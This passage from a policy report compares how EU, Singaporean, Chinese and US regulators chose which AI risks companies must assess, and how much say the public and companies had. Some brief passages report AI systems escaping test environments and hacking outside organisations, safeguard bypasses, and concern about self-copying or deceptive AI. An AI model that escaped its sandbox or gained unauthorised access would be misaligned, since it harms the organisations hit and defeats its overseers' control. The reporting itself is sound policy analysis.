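| Loss of control | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
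| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Discrimination | Main list | Main list | For potential consideration | Companies must consider it |
| Privacy | Possible addition | Companies must consider it | For potential consideration | Companies must consider it |

Under the third draft, a company had to assess the four risks on the main list for every model covered by the rules. It had to assess any other risk only if it could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. For these other risks, it did not have to define risk tiers, the levels it would use to decide whether a risk was acceptable.

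Suppose a company discovers that its new model gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign-sounding names. Under the second draft, it would have had to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination and say what level would be unacceptable. Under the third draft, it could skip that assessment by arguing that older and weaker models do the same thing, so the problem is not specific to advanced capabilities. It would only have to record its choice of risks in its report to the AI Office.

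### The dispute over discrimination

The drafters said they shortened the list to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the AI Act's definition required. They also said that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that other rules, including EU data protection law and the Act's rules on finished AI systems, dealt with them better.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that this reading of the Act was too narrow. The Act's introductory text names harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) added that a risk can become systemic because many people use a model, even if the model's most advanced capabilities do not cause it. Caroli had worked on the Act for a member of the European Parliament, and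 the other two were taking part in drafting the code. The Act's lead negotiators made the same legal argument in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

The Act may have allowed the drafters to remove discrimination from the main list, but it clearly did not force them to. On wording alone, they have a good case, because the Act's definition says that a systemic risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities and mentions the models' reach only as one way for the impact to be significant. But the definition had not changed since December, when the same drafters had treated discrimination as a systemic risk.

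Discrimination may also depend more on a model's capabilities than the drafters assumed. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cite research showing that advanced models still discriminate, but covertly. If the reasons for a biased decision are harder to detect in more capable models, part of the risk is specific to advanced models, and experience with older ones is a poor guide to it.

Another problem with the argument about other laws is that companies building products on a model often cannot see the data it was trained on. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a collection of images that developers had used to train AI. Outside researchers found sexual images of children in it, which they could do because the collection was public. Most training data is secret, so only the developer can check and clean it.

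The drafters had taken discrimination off the main list partly because the AI Act covered it elsewhere. Legislators later weakened this argument by postponing some of those other rules. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Data protection law still applies in the meantime.

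In a joint letter to Virkkunen, published as CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), several groups also protested that the third draft weakened protection against sexual images of children and intimate images shared or made without consent. This was a smaller change than the one to discrimination, because neither kind of image had been on the second draft's main list. Legislators have since amended the Act to ban AI systems for producing such material from 2 December 2026, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The ban will probably help victims more than a mention in the code would have, but it does not require developers of general-purpose models to add this risk to their assessments.

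### Pressure from companies and from Washington

Companies mainly objected that the code would hold back innovation. In a confidential lobbying paper from early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that threatened AI innovation in the EU (Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*). The US government's mission to the EU also opposed the code in a letter to the Commission. At the civil society workshop in March, one participant argued for fewer requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations.

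The list became shorter soon after the companies complained, which suggests that their pressure had some effect. But Meta's quoted complaint was about the whole draft and does not mention discrimination. The drafters may simply have wanted companies to focus their testing on a few catastrophic risks, as most testing institutes do.

The drafters explained their main changes in notes throughout the third draft, which makes the influence of comments easier to trace than with NIST's guidelines. Participants thought 12 months was too short for companies to keep records of serious incidents, so the drafters extended the period to 36 months. They also changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because participants found the original name clearer. The drafters did not identify in the notes which participants asked for each change.

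Other changes made companies' work easier. The drafters dropped a requirement to evaluate models again every six months and gave companies until November 2025 to find suitable outside assessors. The second draft required each signatory to publish an edited version of its risk policies and model reports, but the third required this only where it was necessary for assessing or reducing a risk. That was a loss for the public, which can hardly comment on a company's choice of risks without seeing it.

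Lobbying continued after the last survey closed. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote at the end of June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage. Most of the 1,000 participants had no comparable chance to respond to those companies' requests.

### The final code and who signed it

The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats fundamental rights somewhat better than the third draft did. Besides the four compulsory risks, companies must consider several broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and identify any systemic risks their model poses. They can therefore no longer skip fundamental rights, but they still make the first judgment about whether discrimination by their model counts as a systemic risk.

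Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that important provisions on fundamental rights were in the final text and that "model providers obtained important concessions" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* welcomed the progress on rights but criticised the closed-door process with industry. Civil society groups had campaigned for these provisions, but support from the elected politicians who wrote the law may have mattered more than a few hundred more survey responses would have.

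By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an account by an organisation that took part in the drafting. DeepSeek is not on the list either. The Act still requires companies that offer models in the EU without signing to assess systemic risks. They can propose their own way of doing this, and the AI Office has to decide whether it is good enough.

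### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The AI Omnibus did not postpone the AI Office's enforcement powers or change the code's list of risks.

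The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict access to a model in the EU and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Neither the UK nor the US institute has powers like these.

The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit this small will have to choose which companies and risks to look at first, and the public has no formal part in that choice.

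On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

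In October Virkkunen discussed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned an OpenAI agent that had left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

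The two incidents involved cyberattacks and loss of control, which are both on the main list of risks. But when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it said that providers of the most advanced models had to address threats to fundamental rights as well as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are three of the four compulsory risks. This statement gives the AI Office a basis for challenging a company that has left discrimination out of its assessment.

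Members of the public can also try to start a case through the complaints system that the Commission has set up under the Act. 高 reports that any person or organisation can use it to report a suspected breach within the AI Office's exclusive remit. For example, someone could complain that a company had failed to consider discrimination properly. However, a complaint has to be about a breach of an existing rule, so the public cannot use the system to ask for a new risk to be added to the list.

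### How much the binding law helped

Organised groups had more influence in the EU than they have had in Britain or the United States because the list was tied to a binding law. The UK and US institutes both set bias aside without first consulting the public. In the EU, discrimination was on the main list for two drafts, and the drafters had to defend removing it. Critics could base their arguments on a legal text that mentions fundamental rights, and they got the removal partly reversed.

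The law also gave companies a reason to lobby hard over the list, because every compulsory risk in the EU code could mean more tests and, eventually, a fine. They had little reason to do so over the headings in a British research agenda. Legal force therefore also increased the influence of those with the most money and staff. The Commission could have balanced this by holding civil society workshops as early as the company ones and publishing full minutes of both.

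The process gave ordinary citizens very little influence. The AI Office did not survey a representative sample of Europeans about the list, and most people would have struggled with its questionnaire. The code also did not give the public a say in how much risk is acceptable. Each company still writes its own criteria and uses them to decide whether to go ahead with a model, although the Commission can now intervene.

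The list may change again. In the third draft, the drafters recommended a full review every two years and a faster procedure for emergencies. The first full review would be due around July 2027. The Commission's website for the code mentions no new round of comments on the list so far. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) recommended first publishing a report on the drafting, including how to keep a consultation from becoming overcrowded and which meetings should be open. The companies that signed the code have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply it.

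## Singapore and China: comments on risks to test before launch

Singapore and China each wrote a list of risks and then invited comments on it, whereas the EU asked for views before drafting its list of systemic risks. Singapore's list is in a voluntary guide, while China's is part of an assessment that companies submit when they apply to open a chatbot or similar service to the public. Both lists focus more on the products people use than on the frontier models behind them.

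### Singapore's draft and its tests

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, published a draft "Starter Kit" in May 2025 that explains how to test applications built on large language models. An airline's customer service chatbot, for example, might combine a model from a large AI company with the airline's own documents and filters.

The authority had already run a pilot that paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations using generative AI, in industries such as finance and healthcare. According to a statement on PR Newswire, one of the main findings was that an application's risks often depend on the industry, language and culture in which people use it.

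The draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (FutureCIO, *IMDA unveils world's first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications*, 2025). An adversarial prompt is an input written to get round an application's safeguards. IMDA began with seven baseline tests and planned to add more in response to comments.

The tests run on free software from the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up in 2023 and whose leading members include Google, IBM and Microsoft. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the tests for each risk and the number of prompts, or test inputs, in each test.

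| Risk in the draft | What the tests cover | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | General knowledge in 57 subjects | 17,487 |
| | Facts about Singapore | 276 |
| Undesirable content | Toxic language | 198,884 |
| | Crime, sexual content, hate, weapons, self-harm and unqualified advice | 900 |
| | Legally or culturally sensitive situations in Singapore | 59 |
| Data disclosure | Privacy | 100 |
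| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Prompt injection | 251 |

The number of prompts for each risk is a poor guide to how much that risk matters. The two largest sets are public benchmarks that researchers had built for other purposes. Privacy has only 100 prompts because less material was ready to use, not necessarily because anyone thought it unimportant.

The draft overlaps somewhat with the lists for frontier models. One set of 100 prompts checks whether an application avoids helping people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosive weapons. These prompts test only how the application responds to requests, while the UK institute also wants to know how much help a model could give a determined attacker who got past its refusals. The draft had no category for loss of control.

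### What Singapore changed after the consultation

The consultation lasted four weeks and closed on 25 June 2025. Anyone could comment using an email address printed in The Straits Times, but AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* described the purpose as "to seek industry's views". The final version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), reports feedback from more than 60 companies.

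IMDA thanks banks, consultancies, a hospital, Singapore Airlines, Meta and Mistral, among others, and 24 people who contributed in a personal capacity. But the list includes pilot participants and organisations that supplied case studies, so outsiders cannot tell from it who commented on the draft or what they wanted.

The main change to the list was the addition of a fifth risk, bias in decision making. The AI Verify Foundation had previously put unfair treatment of employees, customers and users among "other" considerations that depended on how a company used AI. Singapore moved bias up its list, while Britain, the United States and the EU moved it down their official lists or removed it.

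Comments may have caused this, but IMDA also drew on the pilot, workshops and recent research. The final kit also cites Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act, although Parliament had passed it before the draft came out. A more general reason is that bias is easier to fit into a guide for applications. A company that uses AI to choose between job applicants makes the decision itself and may have to defend it, whereas the developer of the underlying model is further from the harm.

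The kit recommends two ways of testing for bias. A parity test compares results across groups. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 40 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. The test would find a gap of 15 percentage points, but the men may have had more relevant experience. A perturbation test changes only one attribute, for example by submitting identical applications from a man and a woman. If the tool repeatedly gives them different answers, sex is affecting the result. The UK institute's careers experiment used this method.

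IMDA does not recommend a ready-made benchmark for bias, because each use needs its own definition of fairness. The company has to decide what fairness means, and the people it assesses are not guaranteed a say.

### Companies set the pass mark

Each organisation also chooses which of the five risks to test for and what score is good enough. IMDA advises setting the pass mark before testing, so that nobody can move it after seeing the results. It suggests comparing an application's performance with that of humans, similar products or the model it is built on. For some severe harms, such as content that breaks terrorism laws, IMDA recommends accepting no failures on a benchmark.

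Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and has a default pass mark of 95%. An application tested on all of them could therefore give 80 unsafe answers and still reach the pass mark. But if even one answer contained harmful specialised advice, the agency would have to investigate and fix the problem.

Under the kit's partly commercial advice on choosing risks, companies would generally test an application if its failures could damage their reputation or cause legal trouble. Harms to outsiders may do neither, a gap the Ada Lovelace Institute had already criticised. IMDA partly corrects this by telling companies to consider affected people who never use the product, such as patients whose doctors rely on a diagnosis tool. It does not tell companies to ask those patients which risks worry them.

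Nothing in the kit stops a company from skipping the tests for a risk or launching an application that failed them. A successful comment could improve the kit's advice, but companies would still decide whether to launch.

### China's 31 risks

In October 2023, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). It published the finished version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), at the end of February 2024, so commenting and revision together took less than five months.

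TC260 then prepared a national standard and published another draft for comment in May 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect that November.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each risk in the other three. The last column shows these per-risk minimums multiplied by the number of risks.

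| Group | Risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | Inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow socialism; endangering national security or harming the country's image; separatism and threats to unity or stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence or pornography; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits | 8 | 400 |
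| Discrimination | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | Breaches of intellectual property; unethical business conduct; revealing trade secrets; unfair competition or monopoly; other violations | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; breaches of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations | 7 | 140 |
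| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice | Grossly inaccurate content; unreliable content that does not help the user | 2 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can decide how to distribute the other 870 questions.

The first group protects the political order as well as the public. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated each version of the document. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a draft in 2024, also called *Cybersecurity Technology*. CSET concluded in its note on that draft that the main aim was to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable, such as pornography, hate speech and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

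Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the prohibitions in TC260's 2023 draft generally matched China's existing rules on internet content, though they were more detailed in places. As with the American list of misuse risks, the government had chosen many of the risks before anyone could comment.

### How a service passes

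The 2025 standard sets out the test in an appendix. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from its bank and has people check the answers. It also checks the answers to at least 1,000 questions with automated tools, such as keyword searches. The main measure is what the standard calls the qualified rate:

qualified rate = answers containing none of the 31 risks ÷ answers checked

The rate must be at least 90% in both checks. Because this is a single rate for all 31 risks, a service can do very badly on one of them and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 has 50 questions about gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25. A chatbot that gave a sexist answer to all 25 and made no other mistakes would score 97.5% and pass this part of the assessment. Singapore's advice to accept no failures on the worst content is stricter in this respect, though companies don't have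 to follow it.

Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when a model refuses to answer. One contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300. The other contains questions it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample.

The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A general chatbot that refuses to discuss politics would therefore fail. To pass, it has to answer acceptable questions about the state without producing content from the first group.

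The standard applies to training data too. Before using data from a website or other source, the company has to check a sample, and it cannot use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". This mainly means content with any of the risks in the first four groups, so the political categories also restrict the data a model can be trained on.

### From the assessment to launch

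Article 17 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other government bodies issued in July 2023, gives the security assessment legal force. SESEC explains that TC260's 2024 document supplied a clear standard for that assessment. Under the first draft, a company would assess its service against every requirement, then submit the results with its application to launch online.

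The 2025 standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the same filing process. The filing therefore depends on a service's possible influence on the public rather than on dangerous capabilities, which are the basis for the UK institute's choice of models.

Under the 2024 document, a company could assess its own service or hire someone else to do it. If it assessed the service itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance had to sign the report. The company had to mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. A service that failed some requirements would "partially" meet the standard, and the company could explain how it planned to fix the problem. The authorities therefore consider the test results but still make the decision themselves.

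The national standard is formally less binding than its role in launches suggests. The catalogue entry for the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classes it as "recommended". CSET also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies are competing fiercely and updating their models quickly. Even so, a company that needs officials to accept its filing has a strong reason to follow the standard, because they use it to judge the filing.

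### What changed between the Chinese drafts

The list of risks barely changed after two rounds of comments. It had 31 entries in October 2023 and still has 31. In the first revision, TC260 removed the words "ethnic discrimination" from the entry on ethnic hatred, but the list's second group of risks already covered ethnic discrimination. The 90%, 95% and 5% thresholds also stayed the same.

TC260 did change other requirements, often making them easier to meet. The 2023 draft required generated content to contain no errors, which no chatbot could achieve. In the 2024 version, TC260 asked companies to use technical measures to reduce errors. It also dropped a daily limit on children's conversations with chatbots and a specific rule on written consent for using biometric data such as faces. Companies may have asked for these changes, but TC260 did not link any of them to a particular comment.

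In 2024, TC260 added a passage about dangers similar to those that concern the UK institute. It told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But these dangers were not among the 31 risks, so companies did not have to write test questions about them. The passage does not appear in the 2025 standard. A service can complete this assessment without a test for loss of control, though Chinese authorities may deal with these dangers elsewhere.

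Some companies helped write the standard, which gave them much more influence than a commenter could expect. The preface to the 2025 version names 41 drafting organisations, of which 23 are companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei. The rest are universities, laboratories and state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. No consumer group or trade union is on the list. In the EU, by contrast, AI companies had privileged meetings with the drafters but were not drafters themselves.

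The public has a clearer role after launch. Companies must give people a way to complain, such as a phone number or email address, and set a time limit for dealing with complaints. A complaint could lead a company to correct a chatbot's answers, but the standard has no process for complaints to add a risk to the list.

### Legal force without popular control

A comment on the Chinese draft could, in principle, have had more effect than one on Singapore's, because persuading TC260 to add a risk would have changed a test that companies take before launch, whereas IMDA's draft was for a guide.

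The list has legal force, but the public does not control it. China has no competitive national election in which voters could remove the people who approve the list or rule on a filing. The first group of risks makes this worse by restricting the political argument people would need to have in order to challenge the list. A chatbot might fail the test for arguing that citizens should be able to vote the Communist Party out, so somebody who believed this could hardly ask TC260 to remove the entry on subverting the state, even though the comment period was open.

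Singaporeans elect the parliament their government answers to, although the same party has governed since before independence in 1965. They could in theory vote for a government that would make the Starter Kit compulsory. While it remains voluntary, companies decide what to test and what to launch.

The contents of a list are also weak evidence of who controls it. China's has nine entries on discrimination and two on privacy and personal information, subjects that the UK institute no longer names in its six domains. On privacy, the Chinese list matches the concerns in British and American surveys better than the UK list does, because Chinese officials and the organisations they worked with chose to include it. They can also widen the test without another consultation. The last entry in the first group covers anything else the law prohibits, so a new law on online content is enough to add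 to what a chatbot must not say.

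## Two ways of deciding on release: open weights in 2024 and withheld models in 2026

Before launching a chatbot, companies in China can read the test it has to pass. The United States has no equivalent, and American developers usually decide for themselves when to release a model. In 2024 the federal government asked the public whether to limit open weights, and concluded that it should not. In 2026 it held back two companies' models without asking the public, and it has refused to publish the framework it wrote for reviewing later models.

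### The open-weights consultation

President Biden's October 2023 executive order called for a public consultation on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, ran the consultation and accepted written comments for 30 days, until 27 March 2024.

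It asked about the risks and benefits of open weights for the economy, communities, individuals and national security, and about suitable policies and regulations. It also asked how to define "open" or "widely available", according to Mondaq's *AI Regulatory Update*. Defining these terms is difficult. For example, if a company sends its weights to 500 approved laboratories, the public cannot download them, but a leak from any one laboratory would make them available to everyone. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) describes the task as drawing "difficult definitional lines between amorphous concepts".

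Unlike the US institute's notices, this one was about release itself. People could answer that the government should stop companies from publishing weights, so the problem of Dahl's executive committee did not arise, at least for this form of release.

NTIA received 332 comments and also sought views directly from interested groups. Commenters included think tanks and two business associations, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and SIIA (*Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment*, 2024). The comments are on a public website, so anyone can compare them with the final report.

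### Arguments about open weights

The main argument for open weights is that they let more people use and study a model. Small companies, researchers, charities and individuals can adapt it without asking a large developer for permission. NTIA thought open weights might also speed up AI safety research but could make serious harm more likely and more widespread.

The main argument against open weights is that the developer loses control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a dangerous user or repair a faulty safeguard. Once it has published the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the company can do nothing about copies they have already downloaded.

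Supporters of open weights often compare them to open-source software. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2024) accepts that open weights bring some of the same benefits but points out important differences. For example, programmers can read open-source code and fix flaws they find, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and even the developer cannot understand most of what they do.

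Withers also expected rising costs and secrecy to lengthen the time open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. If open models are a year behind, officials who find a dangerous ability in a closed model have about a year to act before people can download a model with the same ability. They may not have time to consult anyone if the gap is only three months.

### NTIA's recommendation

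In its report of 30 July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights "for currently available systems" (NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024)). That wording left room to restrict later models. NTIA also wanted the government to encourage standards and, if appropriate, compel audits and disclosures, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

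The recommendation depended on marginal risk, the test SIIA also urged the US institute to use that year. NTIA looked at the risks specific to publishing weights and set aside the general risks of AI (Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024)).

The report covers the benefits that supporters of openness had described, such as innovation and research, and the security risks that worried their opponents. It is hard to tell how much the comments changed the conclusion. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, had described both the benefits and the "serious risks" when he opened the consultation (NTIA), so commenters may mostly have supplied evidence for a compromise that officials already favoured. NTIA could only advise the president. The process was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though the question was unusually direct.

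Monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them is risky because officials can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but they cannot recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Restrictions would also have had drawbacks, including for researchers trying to make AI safer, and NTIA had not found enough extra danger in existing models to justify them. Its policy was reasonable as long as someone tested new models properly and acted on the results.

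The public has since lost some of the information it needs to judge whether that is happening. In June 2026 officials told the US institute to pause its public reports on the models it reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

### Testing before release

By then the institute was testing many models before the public could use them. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models voluntarily since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released.

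Developers often give the institute a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what it can do. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. NIST expected the agreements to lead companies to improve their products voluntarily. It announced no power to stop a release and no way for the public to suggest what the tests should cover.

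### The June executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. He told security agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Companies that took part could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", early users whom the company and the government would choose together. The order stated that this part did not authorise compulsory licensing.

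A classified test of cyber ability would therefore determine which models the government reviewed. Under the order alone, a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons might not qualify for review. The order did not provide for a comment period in which the public could have raised this.

AI companies had more opportunity to influence the terms. A May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected that draft and signed one that allowed 30.

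### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export its Fable and Mythos models or give any foreign person access to them (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government.

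Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not separate foreign users from the rest in time. Customers lost models they relied on, with almost no warning.

The government did not publish the letter when it sent it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said that officials were concerned about reported ways to bypass its safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because officials had not based it on formal testing or agreed thresholds. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

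Commerce first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or promises had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore could not tell how to avoid the same controls.

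The withdrawal may well have been justified. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which sharply criticizes the administration, concedes that another government might have done the same. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which gave people a reason to suspect a political motive. Publishing the grounds for the withdrawal would have helped them judge whether that suspicion was fair.

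### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The administration approved a broad launch around 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

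No published order compelled OpenAI to wait. But Anthropic had just lost its two best models even though, as far as the public knew, it had refused nothing, so OpenAI could hardly assume that refusing would be safe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had in practice established an involuntary approval system, and the Center for American Progress, whose politics are very different, agrees.

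"Licensing" is an exaggeration in one respect, because a licensing system normally has published conditions and a decision that the applicant can challenge. The participating companies have neither. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, warns that they can do little to dispute a decision that their model is covered, because the evidence is classified. Just Security also argues that the administration could not lawfully create compulsory licensing without authority from Congress.

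### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told the companies that the administration would not publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

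The public knows about the framework mainly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The framework excludes open models, so they remained free of federal review two years after NTIA's report, although the administration was already considering including them (The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026)).

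Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump in September to release the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards and how the process works. They also feared that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would strengthen those companies' market position.

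Protect Democracy had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September when the agencies produced nothing. On 30 October the government told it that officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index:

| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons given |
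|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberations |
| A May draft of an executive order, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

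The national security exemption covers information that the government has properly classified. But in August a White House official had reportedly said that the framework was unclassified, but that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" it. Officials may have classified some of it later, or the official may have been wrong. No court ruling on the exemptions has been reported.

### The September accord

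On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on their internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though its supporters call it "morally binding" (Free Press Journal 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

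In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

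The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked other organisations. But the companies will write the minimum standards themselves and hire the people who check them. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its standards or an auditor's findings, or to ask the public about either.

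### Who had a say in 2026

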